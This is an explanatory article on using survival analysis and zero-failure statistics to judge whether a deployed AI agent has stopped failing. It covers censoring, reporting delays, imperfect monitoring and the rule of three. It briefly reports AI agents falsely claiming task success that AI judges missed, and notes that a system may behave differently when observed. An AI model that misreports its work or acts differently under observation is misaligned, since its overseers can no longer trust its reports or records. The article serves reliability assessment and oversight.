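# Estimating when a deployed AI system has effectively stopped failing

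## What it would mean for failures to have stopped

Estimating when a deployed AI system has effectively stopped failing is a statistical problem. An operator who logs a system's serious failures may go weeks or months without seeing a new one. The operator must then decide how far to rely on the absence of failures, for example whether to widen the system's permissions, reduce human review or offer the system to more customers. The methods for making this judgement come mostly from medicine, where researchers ask whether patients who have not relapsed are cured, and from reliability engineering, where engineers ask a similar question about machines and software.

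A period without observed failures has three possible explanations. The system may contain nothing that could still cause a failure. It may contain defects that cause failures so slowly or so rarely that none has appeared yet. Or its defects may need conditions that have not arisen since observation began, such as an unusual kind of request, a new version of a connected tool, or a 29 February for an agent that mishandles dates. Longer observation under the same conditions will eventually expose slow or rare failures, but never defects whose triggers are absent from those conditions.

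In an invented example, a vendor installs the same AI agent at 1,000 customer sites, leaves it unchanged for 12 months, and records the month of each site's first serious failure. The counts for the first seven months are 20, 15, 10, 7, 4, 3 and 1. No other site has a serious failure in the last five months, so 60 sites have had at least one and 940 have had none. The numbers have to be invented because the field still lacks a repository that pairs the failures of AI agents with how much the agents were used, as Pan, Hong and Xie point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026).

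### Failures, faults and exposure

A failure is an event in which the system does something its requirements forbid. A fault is a lasting property of the system that produces failures on some inputs. This distinction is standard in computing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault active when it causes an error in the system's state and dormant otherwise, and note that many errors never reach the user as failures. A period with no observed failures is therefore direct evidence about failures but only indirect evidence about faults.

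The gap between the two matters more for AI than for conventional software, where people usually assume that programmers find and fix faults during testing. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) argue that an AI algorithm may contain intrinsic errors that nobody can remove, and that its performance depends more heavily on its operating environment.

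What counts as a failure is partly a choice. Pan and colleagues include policy violations, unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use alongside wrong outputs. They would even count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if the agent reached it through an invalid argument. An agent with no recorded failures in its outcomes could have many under that definition, so the operator has to choose a definition before calling the record free of failures.

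Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Depending on the system, its natural unit might be requests, tool calls, hours of work or miles. For the invented record it is the site-month, one site running the agent for one month. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and a count without exposure can badly mislead. For example, California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. In the data that Pan and colleagues analyzed, covering December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times as high (0.593 versus 0.083).

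### A threshold for "effectively stopped"

Operators rarely need to know that failure is impossible. They need to know whether to expect any failures over the use they have planned. A system has effectively stopped failing when its failure rate, multiplied by its planned future exposure, falls below a tolerance that the operator stated in advance. Writing λ for the failure rate, E for the planned exposure and ε for the tolerance, the condition is:

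λ × E < ε

(If the rate will change over the period, the total of expected failures across the period replaces the product.)

Suppose the vendor plans to run the agent for another 12 months at the 940 sites that have not failed, or 11,280 site-months, and will tolerate 0.1 expected failures. The failure rate then has to be below about one per 113,000 site-months. The five months without failures at those sites amount to 4,700 site-months, about a twenty-fourth of 113,000. Whether failures have effectively stopped depends on the vendor's plans as well as on the agent, because at ten times as many similar sites, an agent with exactly that failure rate would produce one expected failure instead of 0.1.

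There is a precedent in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires catastrophic failure conditions in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the term as a condition that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type, and gives a guideline probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, the expected number of occurrences is 0.1 for a fleet that flies 100 million hours in total. The guideline is looser for less severe conditions, at one in 10 million for hazardous ones and one in 100,000 for major ones. The FAA adds that a calculation alone is generally not enough to establish that a condition is extremely improbable, because both the analysis and its inputs are uncertain.

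A failure rate of exactly zero is a much stronger claim. It would meet the condition for any planned exposure and any tolerance, and it requires that no fault exists that could cause the failures in question. Medical researchers often mean something weaker when they speak of cure. In studies of mortality, where no patient is immune to death, the "cured" are those whose risk becomes negligible after long enough follow-up, as Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026). An AI system might effectively stop failing in much the same sense.

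At the other extreme, a system can settle into stable behavior while continuing to fail. Zoox's cars are an example. Pan and colleagues estimated that their disengagement rate changed by 0.8% a month, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. They caution that the trend is uncertain because Zoox drove relatively few miles. If the disengagement rate stayed the same, another million miles would bring nearly 600 disengagements. Hong and colleagues describe a model, proposed by Bastani and Chen in 1990, that would produce this pattern. It adds together two independent streams of failures, one whose rate declines over time and one whose rate stays fixed. The total rate falls at first and then levels off at the fixed rate, which further testing does not reduce. An operator who checks only whether the failure rate has stopped falling could mistake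 this plateau for success.

### Many deployments or one stream, fixed or changing

The invented record follows many deployments, each up to its first failure. Statisticians call this time-to-event data. The California records differ because the same car can disengage repeatedly, producing a series of dated events. Hong and colleagues expect software failures in AI systems to appear mainly as recurrent events like these, and time-to-failure data to come mainly from hardware.

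With data from 1,000 sites, an analyst can ask what share of them will never fail, and the timing of the early failures gives some information about the sites that have not yet failed. A company that runs one agent in one place has only a single sequence of failures, perhaps becoming less frequent, so it has to ask what the failure rate will be from now on.

First-failure data also drop a site once it has failed, so the invented record doesn't show whether the 60 failed sites went on failing every week afterwards. The 1,000 sites all run one agent with one set of faults, unlike 1,000 patients with separate bodies. The sites differ in their operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that the agent meets in use. A site that would never fail is one whose requests never reach a fault. Because the agent is shared, a change in one common tool could also set off failures at hundreds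 of sites on the same day. Standard survival methods assume that units fail independently, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together.

It also matters whether anyone changed the system while failures were being recorded. In the example, first failures fell from 20 a month to none even though the vendor repaired nothing. Sorting alone can produce such a decline, because the sites whose requests most readily reach a fault fail early and leave the count, and the remaining sites are less prone to fail. If the vendor had been retraining or patching the agent, the same numbers might reflect successful repairs, and the later data would come from a different system than the earlier data.

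Avižienis and colleagues count every modification made during use as maintenance, and treat maintenance as a form of development, with the same opportunities to introduce new faults. Pan and colleagues apply the idea to AI by treating each retraining, policy revision or retained self-update as a repair with its own version number. In their view, evidence about a system stops being valid when the model, the documents it consults or its tools change. A revised prompt or a new tool can therefore alter the system's behavior even if the model's weights (the numerical values set by training) stay fixed.

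### The survival curve and its flat end

The failure times of the 940 sites without a failure are right-censored, meaning that observation ended before any failure occurred. The vendor knows only that a first failure, if one ever happens, will come after month 12. Discarding these sites would leave only sites that failed within seven months, while recording them as permanent successes would assume that they will never fail, which is what the vendor is trying to find out.

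The usual solution is to estimate the survival function, S(t), the probability that a unit has not failed by time t. The standard estimator comes from Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. It takes each time t_j at which failures occur, counts the units n_j still under observation just before that time and the failures d_j among them, and multiplies together the shares that came through:

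S(t) = product of (1 − d_j / n_j) over all failure times t_j up to t

A censored unit counts in n_j until the analyst stops observing it.

Kaplan and Meier use two batches of test items to show why censored items, those still working when observation ends, should be counted. In a batch of 100 followed for two years, 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. In a batch of 1,000 followed for only one year, 750 fail and 250 are censored. Across both batches, 280 of 1,100 items survive the first year, or 0.255. Only the small batch provides evidence about the second year, which 15 of its 30 remaining items survive, or 0.5. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimated probability of surviving two years of about 0.127. Dropping the 250 censored items would instead give 15 out of 850, or 0.018, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

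The invented record is an easier case, because all 1,000 sites stay under observation until they fail or the 12 months end. The fractions cancel, so the estimate is the share of sites that have not yet failed.

| Month | Sites at risk | First failures | Share surviving the month | Estimated S(t) at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 980 | 15 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
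| 3 | 965 | 10 | 0.990 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 955 | 7 | 0.993 | 0.948 |
| 5 | 948 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.944 |
| 6 | 944 | 3 | 0.997 | 0.941 |
| 7 | 941 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.940 |
| 8–12 | 940 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.940 |

The method assumes that censoring is noninformative, meaning that units that are no longer observed are as likely to fail later as those that still are (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, *Survival Analysis Part I*, 2003). Customers who cancel because the agent has been getting worse would violate this assumption. In the invented record, observation ends on the same date for everyone, so the assumption holds, provided that every failure reached the vendor's log.

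The curve drops quickly, then slowly, and stays flat at 0.94 from the end of month 7. So an estimated 94% of sites survive to month 12, but the share that will never fail could be lower. With 1,000 sites, a conventional 95% interval for survival to month 12 runs from about 0.925 to 0.955, but for any later date it provides only a ceiling. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a sample in which half die on the first day and the other half are still alive after 1,000 days. They write that one should report 0.50 as the chance of surviving 1,000 days, not as the chance of surviving forever. When the longest observation is censored, their estimate beyond that time can lie anywhere between zero and its last value, which for the agent is 0.94.

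The flat stretch is evidence that some sites may never fail. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues list two visual signs of this, a plateau above zero and a falling rate of events before it, and the invented record has both. But the height of the plateau estimates the cure fraction, the share of units that would never fail, only if the curve would have stayed level after the study ended. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) makes this condition explicit. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, describe how a plateau can form too early. If the failure times of the units that will eventually fail have a long right tail, the late failures come after observation ends, and the curve levels off before it reaches its true limit. For example, the 60 failed sites might be those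 that sent the agent a troublesome kind of request every week, while many of the other 940 send one every few years.

Examining the 940 sites one at a time would not settle the question. *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (2021) notes that nobody can know whether a particular censored unit is immune; a flat end to the curve is evidence only about the group. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues add that if observation stops too soon, immune units and units that would fail later look identical in the data.

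The curve describes survival only under the conditions of those 12 months, so it does not reflect faults that those conditions never triggered. Even a plateau that would have lasted forever under the same conditions offers little assurance if, in month 13, the agent starts receiving contracts from the vendor's customers in a language it has not processed before.

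## How failures go missing from the record

The flat stretch in the invented record is only as accurate as the log it comes from. In practice, a site may leave the record before it fails, or a failure may go unlogged. Most of these gaps make an agent look more reliable than it is.

### Sites that leave before failing

The least harmful gap is administrative censoring, in which observation ends on a date unrelated to how the agent is performing. It leaves later events unrecorded but does not bias the estimate for the months observed.

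Departures connected with failure are more harmful because the Kaplan-Meier estimator uses the sites still under observation to stand in for those that have left. If 855 sites remain and seven of them fail in a month, the estimator applies the same failure rate, seven in 855, to the departed sites. This works only if leaving is unrelated to future failures, a condition called noninformative censoring.

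Cancellations by dissatisfied customers are informative censoring. Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026), in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference*, describe the same problem in cancer trials, where patients whose health is deteriorating withdraw early and the Kaplan-Meier curve therefore overestimates survival. AI users may behave similarly. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Among failures that users did not openly complain about, the most common pattern was that the conversation ended abruptly and without explanation. Potts and Sudhof think this is probably often a reaction to the failure.

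To see how large the error could be, suppose that 100 of the vendor's 1,000 sites had cancelled at the end of month 3 without a logged failure, and that the later failures all occurred at the remaining sites. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival to month 12 would be 0.938. The true figure would be 0.84 if all 100 departed sites would have failed by then, and 0.94 if none would have. The standard estimate is therefore close to the most optimistic value. *Survival Analysis Part IV* suggests this kind of best-case and worst-case comparison, but notes that it works best when few subjects have left, in which case the possible bias is small anyway.

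Following more sites under the same conditions would not narrow the range. As *HACSurv* (2024) explains, Tsiatis proved in 1975 that even when failure and censoring are related, a model in which they are independent can produce exactly the same observed data. So no test of the record alone can show how strongly the two are related. *The C-index illusion* (2026) has this problem with hard drive failure data, so it recalculates its results under a range of assumed relationships, from none to strong.

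Other remedies also rely on assumptions. An analyst can give extra weight to remaining sites that resemble the departed ones, but this corrects only for differences that the vendor recorded. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the relationship between failure and censoring times by assuming a particular mathematical form for each. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates* (2026) takes a similar approach for populations in which some units never fail. A vendor could probably learn more by asking departing customers why they left and checking their final logs.

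A site may also leave the record because the vendor replaces the model before it has failed. Replacement is a competing risk, an event that prevents the failure from happening. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) shows how competing risks can be mistaken for cure. Of 1,406 leukemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. When the analysis treats those deaths as ordinary censoring, the curves for relapse level off at about 0.85, and older patients have a higher estimated chance of cure in a cure model, though the difference is not statistically significant. In fact, older patients were more likely to die before they could relapse.

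The cure model also overestimated how many patients would relapse, because it calculated the risk as if no patient would die first. Its estimates for the two age groups were 13% and 16%, compared with 10.9% and 14.0% in an analysis that accounted for the deaths.

For an AI system, the right figure depends on the decision. An analyst can directly estimate the share of sites where the model fails before its replacement, without assuming that failure and replacement are independent. But a vendor that replaces every model after three months could find that this share is tiny and still know nothing about how a model would behave in its twelfth month. If the vendor plans to keep the next model for a year, it needs the hypothetical share that would fail without replacement, and it must assume that it did not replace the most troublesome installations first.

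### Failures with uncertain dates and late reports

Some failures are discovered only at an audit. If the vendor audits its sites in months 3, 6 and 12, a failure it finds at the last audit could have happened at any time in the preceding six months. Statisticians call this interval censoring. Recording the audit date as the failure date places the failure too late, so estimated survival is too high between audits.

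The curve also stays flat between audits, however the agent behaves. Putter and Andersen point to published medical trials whose curves drop at scheduled assessments and stay level in between. They warn that when assessments become less frequent late in a study, the lack of checks can look like a plateau. The vendor's five months without failures would mean nothing if its last audit had been in month 7. An analyst can avoid this error by recording the start and end of the interval in which each failure occurred and using a method that accepts intervals.

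Until a failure is reported, the site where it happened looks the same in the record as a site that has not failed. This delay distorts the record most in the latest months, which an operator relies on to argue that failures have stopped. Reports can take days, weeks or months to reach public incident databases, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), and the EU AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report serious incidents.

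Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays with a method called nowcasting. They tabulate past cases by when each occurred and how long it took to be reported, then use those delays to estimate how many recent cases are still missing. If three failures from last month have reached the log, and 60% of reports usually arrive by this point, the estimated total is five. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* argues that recent counts are usable if the pattern of delays is stable. In the fall of 2020, such a correction could have given New York City earlier warning that COVID-19 cases were rising.

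Dividing a count of zero by 0.6 still gives zero, so the vendor can reduce the exposure instead. Suppose half of all failures reach the log in the month they happen, 80% by the end of the next month, and all of them a month later. The last five months then count as 940 × (3 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 4,042 site-months of exposure instead of 4,700.

Many failures are never reported. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

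### Failures that nobody notices

Several studies from 2026 examined failures that raised no alarm. They define "silent" differently, so their percentages are not estimates of one common quantity.

Potts and Sudhof studied failures that users did not point out. Of their 100,000 conversations, 62,557 contained some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. They estimated that monitoring based on complaints and corrections would catch about 12% of failures. When four newer models answered 2,000 of the original requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. These figures depend on what an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged to be a failure. They also include problems much milder than those a vendor would log as serious,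 such as a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

Bajaj (2026) studied more consequential cases in *Evaluation Blindness*, collecting 36 incidents from verifiable public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and company postmortems. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. These 19 included all five failures of evaluation systems but none of the four infrastructure failures.

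The 53% figure is rough. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent; a second annotator labeled 20 incidents, but only by type of failure. The collection consists of public incidents, which tend to be severe, and it includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which is conventional software. More importantly, the collection could not include incidents that nobody discovered, so the share of all failures that go unnoticed could be much higher.

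*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows a single system more closely, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, yet a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures. In one case, error messages entered a store of source material, and a language model turned them into a confident report about a "platform crisis" that never happened.

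The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, a backup was failing, and the operating system was also blocking the tools Wu used to investigate it. The blocked tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Separately, 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The lack of alerts from these tools and checks was therefore not evidence that the system was working.

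Wu selected only silent incidents, so the study cannot show what share of all failures are silent. It covers one system with an unusually attentive operator, who also classified the incidents with help from an AI model. Failures that were still silent when the study ended are missing, so the true delays may be longer.

An agent's report on its own work is a poor substitute for monitoring. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. AI judges often missed these false claims because they treated long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. Passing tests can also be misleading. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of AI agents, many of them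 security omissions that ordinary tests did not expose.

### Correcting for imperfect detection

Suppose a monitor catches a share d of all failures. If the true failure rate is λ, detected failures occur at the rate d × λ. An upper bound U calculated from the log (the next section explains how) therefore applies only to detected failures, and the bound on the true rate is larger:

λ ≤ U / d

If monitoring detects 40% of failures, the bound becomes 2.5 times as large, because the vendor's 4,700 site-months without a logged failure provide only as much evidence as 1,880 site-months of perfect monitoring. The vendor's threshold of about one failure per 113,000 site-months becomes one detected failure per 282,000 site-months. If a monitor caught only the 12% of failures visible in Potts and Sudhof's conversations, any bound would be about eight times as large.

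If the operator knows only a lower bound on d, the formula should use that lower bound. If d could be arbitrarily close to zero, the log sets no upper bound on the failure rate. The same is true for any type of failure that the log cannot record.

Repeated failures at a site can make it more likely that a monitor catches at least one. If the monitor has a 40% chance of detecting each failure, independently of the others, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of five. But if it cannot recognize that kind of failure, it will miss all five.

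The value of d can also fall as the log records fewer failures. Suppose 80% of failures are obvious and the monitor catches 90% of them, while the other 20% are subtle and it catches 10% of those. The monitor then detects 74% of failures overall. Once the obvious failures have stopped, perhaps because the vendor has fixed their causes, only subtle ones remain and d is 10%. An operator who still used 74% would multiply the bound by 1.35 when the correct factor is 10.

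### Estimating the share of failures detected

Operators can estimate d, the fraction of failures the monitor catches, by seeding failures deliberately and counting how many it detects. If it catches 20 of 50, the estimate is 0.4, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.55. A cautious operator would use the lower end, which makes the bound almost four times as large as it would be if the monitor caught every failure.

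The share of seeded failures that gets noticed depends heavily on which failures the operator seeds. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools that AI agents were using and recorded whether the agents noticed. Six models attempted 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time, but when it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so only 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a seeded fault. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of wrong-value trials regardless of the fault, they noticed the wrong value only about 44% of the time. Asking them to check each result did not improve detection.

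A detector that catches familiar failures may miss new ones. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automated detector for the kind of fabricated output reported in the earlier study. It caught all six known examples in the test set but none of four others for which Wu had designed no rule. Sixteen of 24 past incidents had left nothing in the output for such a detector to read. The detector raised no alerts in 12 days of full operation. Wu concluded that no one could use the live record to tell "nothing to catch" from "cannot catch".

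The other approach is a second, independent review. Suppose the monitor flags 20 failures in a set of outputs, and a person who has not seen the flags finds 25 in the same set, including 10 of the monitor's 20. The monitor caught 10 of the person's 25, so d is about 0.4. The estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50 failures, including 15 that neither the monitor nor the person found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

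This calculation assumes that a failure the monitor misses is no harder for the person to spot. If both tend to overlook the same failures, the estimate of d will be too high. An AI judge that accepts the same false claims of success as the monitor is therefore a poor second reviewer. The estimate is also undefined when neither reviewer finds anything, because it becomes zero divided by zero. During a period without failures, the operator must use seeded failures or a value of d from an earlier period.

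Even with perfect detection, a record made under observation may not carry over to unobserved use if the system's behavior depends on being observed.

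## What a period without failures proves about the failure rate

If the vendor's log is complete, the 940 remaining sites went five months without a failure. A short calculation then gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the record is weaker evidence about whether the failures have ended.

### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The conventional upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

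(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of zero complications. The paper recommends the rule for more than 30 patients, because the approximation is rough in small samples. For 10 trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.30, while the exact bound is 0.26.

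The same reasoning works for continuous exposure. At a failure rate λ, the chance of no failures during exposure E is e^(−λE), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/E. The vendor has 4,700 site-months without a failure, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/4,700, or about one failure per 1,570 site-months.

At the upper bound, the vendor's planned 11,280 site-months would bring 7.2 failures, but it will tolerate only 0.1. To get the bound down to its threshold, the vendor would need about 338,000 site-months without a failure, which would take the 940 sites 30 years. If its monitor catches only 40% of failures, the bound rises to one failure per 630 site-months.

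The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a period without failures would occur at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. For 99% confidence, the bound uses 4.6 instead of 3.

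A clean record may not even show that a new system is better than an old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one has had a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, or 12 times the old agent's risk. If the two were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

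### What the bound covers

The vendor's bound applies to the average rate across the 940 sites, not to each site. It allows up to 0.6 failures a month in total. If all of those failures occurred at ten sites, each of the ten could be failing about once every 17 months while the rest never failed.

It also treats the site-months as independent. If a change to a shared tool makes the agent fail everywhere at once, the vendor has observed five months for that kind of failure, not 4,700 site-months. The upper bound on its rate is 3/5, or 0.6 events a month, and adding more sites would not lower it.

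Adding bounds of this kind also gives too pessimistic a total. If the vendor divided its failures into ten types and added the bounds for each, the total would be ten times the bound for all failures combined, even though both describe the same record of no failures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when analysts combine probabilities that each come from the rule of three.

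### Self-driving cars and training runs

A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, used this calculation to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues report the estimate as 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the 2013 US rate for human drivers of about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles.

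RAND's calculation assumes that the chance of a fatality is the same in every mile. Zhao and colleagues point out that companies update their cars' software during testing, so this assumption may not hold. A fatality could also force a redesign that makes the earlier miles obsolete. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues considered it infeasible to drive the distances needed to demonstrate very low accident rates by road testing alone.

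A more recent proposal uses the same statistics for AI training. Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Repeating this with a different random seed produces a different model, and some of these models barely work. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) looked at the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on the Hugging Face website and found none that reported how often training fails.

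One proposal is to give each training setup a "recipe card" that lists the number of training runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure probability. A run counts as a failure if its model scores below a bar that the developer set beforehand. To show with 90% confidence that at most 10% of runs fail, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure. It takes 59 to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% fail, and 459 to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% fail. Five runs without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 37%, at 90% confidence.

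The method also works when some runs fail. For 90% confidence, the upper bound is then the failure probability at which there is a 10% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer. One setup failed in 3 of 59 runs, or about 5%, but its upper bound was 11%, so the card did not approve it for a tolerance of 10%.

Choi and colleagues tested the cards on 36 setups, running each 59 times. If judged by average score, 27 setups would have passed, but 15 of those failed in more than a tenth of their runs. Nine passed when judged by the cards. One of the nine had no failures in 59 runs on a question-answering task, but the same training procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data.

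### Adding prior beliefs

An operator who wants the probability that the failure rate is low has to use Bayesian inference. The operator starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believed before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it. If every failure rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely under the prior, then after n trials without a failure there is a 95% probability that p is below about 3/(n + 1), which is nearly the same as the rule of three's 3/n.

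The agreement depends on the choice of prior, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Several priors are meant to express ignorance, and they give similar answers with most data but not with zero failures. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, reduces the bound to about 1.9/n, or one failure per 2,450 site-months for the vendor. Some others bring the bound as close to zero as the analyst likes. Winkler and colleagues also point out that these priors give even odds that p is above 0.5, which hardly anyone would believe about a contrast agent.

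They recommend using existing knowledge instead. Suppose radiologists expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit given by the rule of three. Much of that improvement comes from their prior beliefs, so it is only as reliable as their reasons for holding them.

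Zhao and colleagues are more wary of priors, because choosing a convenient distribution usually adds unjustified assumptions. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which computes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with a few stated beliefs. If an assessor is already 90% sure that a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

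A high estimate of the failure rate is not always the cautious choice. Smith, who co-wrote the contrast-agent example, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her about a 2% probability of having the disorder, while using the average of the Bayesian estimate gave about 5%. The supposedly conservative bound made the positive result look more like a false alarm. If a monitor has never raised a false alarm, an operator could make the same mistake by using the upper bound on its error rate to dismiss its first warning.

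### An even chance of lasting as long again

For many decisions, the operator cares less about the failure rate than about the chance of getting through the next period without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated this for software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate λ and a flat prior, in which every value of λ is equally likely. After the clean run, the distribution of λ is:

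p(λ) = t₀ × e^(−λt₀)

For any particular λ, the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the distribution gives:

P(no failure for a further t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. The vendor's chance of completing the planned 11,280 site-months without a failure is 4,700 / 15,980, or 29%.

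The exact figure depends on the flat prior, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. It includes arbitrarily high failure rates and gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. A Jeffreys-style prior would raise the chance of running without failure for another period as long as the test from 50% to 71%. But this kind of adjustment doesn't make the test sufficient evidence when the required failure-free period is thousands of times longer.

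Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but has been tested for only 1,000. They looked for priors that would justify concluding, after the test, that the system met this requirement. In one example, the observer had to believe before the test that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test contributed almost nothing.

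A good record from earlier products is only limited evidence that a new one will be reliable. If a developer's last five systems all met their reliability target, and the developer had no prior idea of its success rate, the estimated chance that the next system will meet its target is 6/7. Littlewood and Wright (1995) studied this case in more detail in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment* and found that even very dependable predecessors increase confidence in a new product only modestly. The main difficulty is knowing how similar the products are. This takes records from many products, and developers usually have long records from only a few. A vendor that relied on the records of its agent's previous versions would face the same limits.

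In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common view that their paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that doubts about whether the simulation is realistic and detects every failure then become more important.

### Testing whether failures have ended

All these calculations treat the failure rate as constant during the quiet period. They don't test whether the rate changed when that period began. Ecologists face the same question when nobody has seen a species for years, and the statistician Andrew Solow developed a simple test for it in 1993.

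Suppose n sightings occurred during an observation period of length T, and the last was at time t. If the sighting rate was constant throughout, each sighting was equally likely to fall at any point in the period. The chance that a particular one came no later than t is t/T, so the chance that all of them did is:

(t / T)^n

A small value is evidence against the hypothesis that sightings were still occurring at the same rate. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a test that starts by assuming the species still exists.

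Suppose a company runs a single agent and records four failures in 12 months, the last at the end of month 7. If the failure rate stayed constant, the probability that all four failures would occur in the first seven months is (7/12)^4, or 0.12. Five months without a failure are therefore not unusual for an agent that is still failing at the same rate. With the last failure at the same point, the company would need to have recorded at least six failures for this probability to fall below the conventional 0.05 threshold.

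For the vendor's 60 failures, the result is (7/12)^60, or about 10^(−14). This rules out a constant rate, but the fall in monthly counts from 20 to 1 had already done so. It doesn't show that the failures ended in month 7, because they might have kept getting rarer.

A steady decline fits the record fairly well. If first failures fell by about 39% every month, the vendor should have expected 1.8 of them in the last five months, with about a one in six chance of seeing none. Fitting the decline to the first seven months alone gives a slower fall of 34% a month, which lowers that chance to about 4%. So the evidence that failures stopped outright rather than faded away is somewhere between negligible and moderate, far weaker than a probability of 10^(−14) would suggest.

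Tests of whether the Caribbean monk seal is extinct show how much can depend on this distinction. Smith and Solow (2011), in *Missing and presumed lost*, list five modern sightings, in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They measure time from the first sighting and exclude it from the count, leaving four sightings over the 96 years to 2011. The constant-rate test gives (37/96)^4, or 0.022, which is conventionally significant. A version that allows sightings to decline exponentially before extinction gives 0.17, which is not. Smith and Solow add that the five sightings show no sign of a decline, so the second version may be too cautious.

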